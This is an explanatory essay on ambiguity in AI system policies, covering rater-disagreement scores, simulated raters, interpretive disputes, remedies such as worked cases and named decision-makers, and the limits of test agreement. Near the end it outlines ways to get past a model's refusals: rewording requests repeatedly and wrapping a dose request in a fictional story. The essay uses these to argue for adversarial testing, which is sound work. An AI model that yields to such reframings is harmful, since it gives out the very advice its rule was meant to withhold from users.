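| Diagnoses a rash from a photo | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains what a blood test measures | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
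| Tells a tired student to sleep more | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

The policy scores 0.625, and four fifths of that comes from differences between people. People disagree about the ambulance case because the policy's text conflicts with its purpose. Telling someone to call an ambulance is medical advice, but the company presumably wanted to protect people's health.

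Suppose the company changes the policy to "The assistant must not diagnose illnesses or recommend medicines, and must direct emergencies to an ambulance." If all four people now agree on every case, the score falls to 0. Then a user asks which of the two drugs her doctor offered has fewer side effects, and the four split evenly on whether answering counts as recommending a medicine. Adding this case raises the score to 0.2. A company can therefore use the score to compare two drafts on the same cases, but a score of 0 doesn't show that a policy is clear.

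Dong and colleagues tested their simulated raters against people, using 20 university speech policies they had written and 20 real campus controversies as cases. Thirty Americans, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged each policy. The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48. With only 20 policies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.75, and the test covered only campus speech. Using simulated raters still worked better than asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was. They may be good enough to find weak points in a draft, but they can't replace a survey of people.

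The researchers also tested the common idea that vague wording helps opponents agree. They scored statements from online public discussions about ride-hailing apps in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria, each of which had two main opinion groups. They measured cross-group support as the agreement rate in the group that agreed less. More ambiguous statements did not get more cross-group support. In a British experiment in which an AI system drafted statements for divided groups, fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous drafts, and more were neutral or agreed slightly. The share who disagreed changed little, so ambiguity seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without persuading opponents.

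This evidence is correlational, and the ambiguity scores came from simulated raters that nobody had checked against people on these topics. Legislators bargaining over a text may also behave differently from members of the public. But the evidence gives companies little reason to keep a rule vague in the hope that more people will accept it.

### Whether a model should pick one reading

In 2023, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the Bible is a borderline case. If a chatbot answers only yes or no, the librarian doesn't learn that the book is borderline, or why.

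They argue that disputes over such words are useful. People who argue about what counts as a "qualified" job applicant have to compare several ideas of a good employee and may find out what they actually want. If a model picks one idea without saying so and returns a ranked list of applicants, that discussion never happens. People and institutions also settle on single readings. But a court has to give reasons and its decisions can be appealed, while a model can apply the same unexplained reading to a huge number of users.

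They therefore object to treating disagreement between models as a fault to remove. They see the disagreement over "humanity's benefit" as a sign that the phrase has several defensible moral readings. They think unanimous agreement might have been worse, because it would have suggested that only one reading was reasonable.

The phrase does seem to have several defensible readings, but disagreement between models is weak evidence of that. Clifford and colleagues found that a single model often gives contradictory answers when it applies the same principle twice, so some disagreements are just noise. To find out whether a phrase has several defensible readings, a company should ask people for their reasons.

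Somebody still has to decide. The school either keeps the book or removes it, and a user with chest pain needs an answer immediately. If the company leaves the word undefined, each model or each run will interpret it differently, and similar users will get different treatment. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful. But it can choose one and still show that the reading is disputed. For example, the district could have asked ChatGPT to list the books on which reasonable readings of the law differ, with the arguments on each side, and let a committee decide about those.

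They also think open wording can hold a coalition together, as when a slogan unites people with different grievances. The results from Taiwan and Austria don't support this for public discussions of policy, though slogans and rules serve different purposes.

### Five responses to disagreement

When a company's raters or models are divided over a case, the response that helps depends on whether individuals are unsure, hold different values, or disagree about whether to follow the rule's text or its purpose.

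| Response | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sharper wording | Doubt about a known boundary; a foreseen conflict of text and purpose | Objections to where the boundary lies |
| Worked cases | Doubt about similar cases; text and purpose, if an example shows which prevails | Which similarities matter in a new case |
| More context | Doubt about the facts | Differing values |
| A named decision-maker | The need for one verdict despite differing values | The disagreement itself |
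| Deferring or asking | Mistakes that a hasty verdict would cause | The decision, which somebody still has to make |

Clearer wording worked for the medical policy because the company could foresee emergencies and write an instruction for them. An explicit rule about interpretation, such as "follow the purpose when the wording would endanger someone", covers more cases but requires the reader to judge what counts as danger. Clearer wording can also help people with different values coordinate, since they often agree on what a text literally means, but it doesn't persuade someone who thinks the rule is wrong.

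**Worked cases** have good experimental support. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) studied three Reddit communities, which had to keep or remove comments, and two demographic groups, which rated how toxic posts were. Some people and models decided using written guidelines, while others saw similar past cases and marked the relevant precedents. In four of the five groups, verdicts made with precedents matched the group's own judgments significantly better, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for models.

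These gains were significant only when the chosen precedents determined the verdict, not when people looked at the precedents and then made up their own minds. A company that adds examples to its specification as illustrations may therefore get less from them than one that requires its model to follow the closest example.

More context helps when people can't tell what happened. In *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), people rated how toxic online comments were and how similar pairs of words were. On the 10% of items that individuals were least certain about, extra context reduced uncertainty by 26% for comments and 21% for word pairs. On the 10% that people disagreed about most, guidelines from a group discussion reduced disagreement by 11% for comments and 22% for word pairs. But giving everyone more context on every item increased disagreement by 2% to 4%, perhaps because people who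 had been unsure used the new facts to reach firm but opposing views.

For the medical assistant, context might be the user's reason for asking about a blood test. Knowing that reason would do little to resolve a disagreement between two people who know all the facts but differ on whether adults should be free to take medical risks.

Legal systems usually settle that sort of disagreement by naming someone to decide. For an AI assistant, someone at the company or an outside panel would decide whether it may compare two drugs, publish the reasons and hear objections. The verdict may still be wrong, but users get a consistent rule and someone to complain to, which they lack when the model's answer is left to training. The decision can then become a worked example for the model to follow.

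**Deferring or asking** suits cases where people disagree and a mistake would be serious. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation system in which a model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the system sends the post to the people who wrote the policy. This catches only cases where the model's verdicts change with the wording, and models often give firm answers where people disagree. Comparing several different models, or keeping a list of case types that have divided human raters, should catch more.

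Whom the assistant should ask depends on what is in doubt. If it is unsure what the user wants, such as whether she would accept a non-refundable ticket, it should ask her. If people disagree about how much risk she may impose on others, her answer can't settle the matter, so the question should go to the decision-maker. In an emergency, the assistant should act on the safest reading, because waiting also has consequences.

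### Agreement on the tested cases

Even if a company's model matches the majority of people on nearly all of a thousand test cases, the company can't conclude that the model understands the rule as people do, because different rules can fit the same verdicts. Clifford and colleagues found two sets of principles that predicted people's choices between chatbot answers almost equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0%. One set emphasised relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while the other favoured inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice. Neither set fits very well, and the difference in accuracy is too small to justify preferring one, yet the two could easily favour different answers to a new question.

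Judges have the same problem with precedents. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that past decisions may support several rules equally well, and the judge then has to choose among them by considering justice, policy or principle. A model also has to generalize from its training examples, and it may do so in a way that few people would.

The average score can hide a model's errors on borderline cases because most test cases are easy. Suppose 95% of the cases are clear and the model gets them all right, but it guesses on the borderline 5%. It will match the majority 97.5% of the time. Someone who wants to get around the rule will use only the borderline cases, where the model is wrong half the time.

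If a model wrongly permits one in a thousand versions of a forbidden request, and its errors are independent, someone who tries a thousand versions has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. Rewording alone can change a model's verdict, as it did when GPT-4 judged insurance claims.

People who exploit a rule often look for requests that comply with its text but defeat its purpose. If the medical assistant refuses to recommend a dose, a user might ask for a short story in which a doctor tells a patient how much to take. Many people would still call this medical advice. A model that has seen only direct requests may classify the story as fiction, even if it matched every human verdict in the original test.

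A better test would include cases written after the rule was final to try to break it, and would report those results separately from the average. It should also include pairs of cases that differ in one detail. For example, replacing a doctor with a vet treating a horse might change people's verdict, but changing the doctor's name should not. The model's answers should change for the same pairs as people's verdicts. The company needs to collect human verdicts on each new case, because without them there is no majority view for the model to match.
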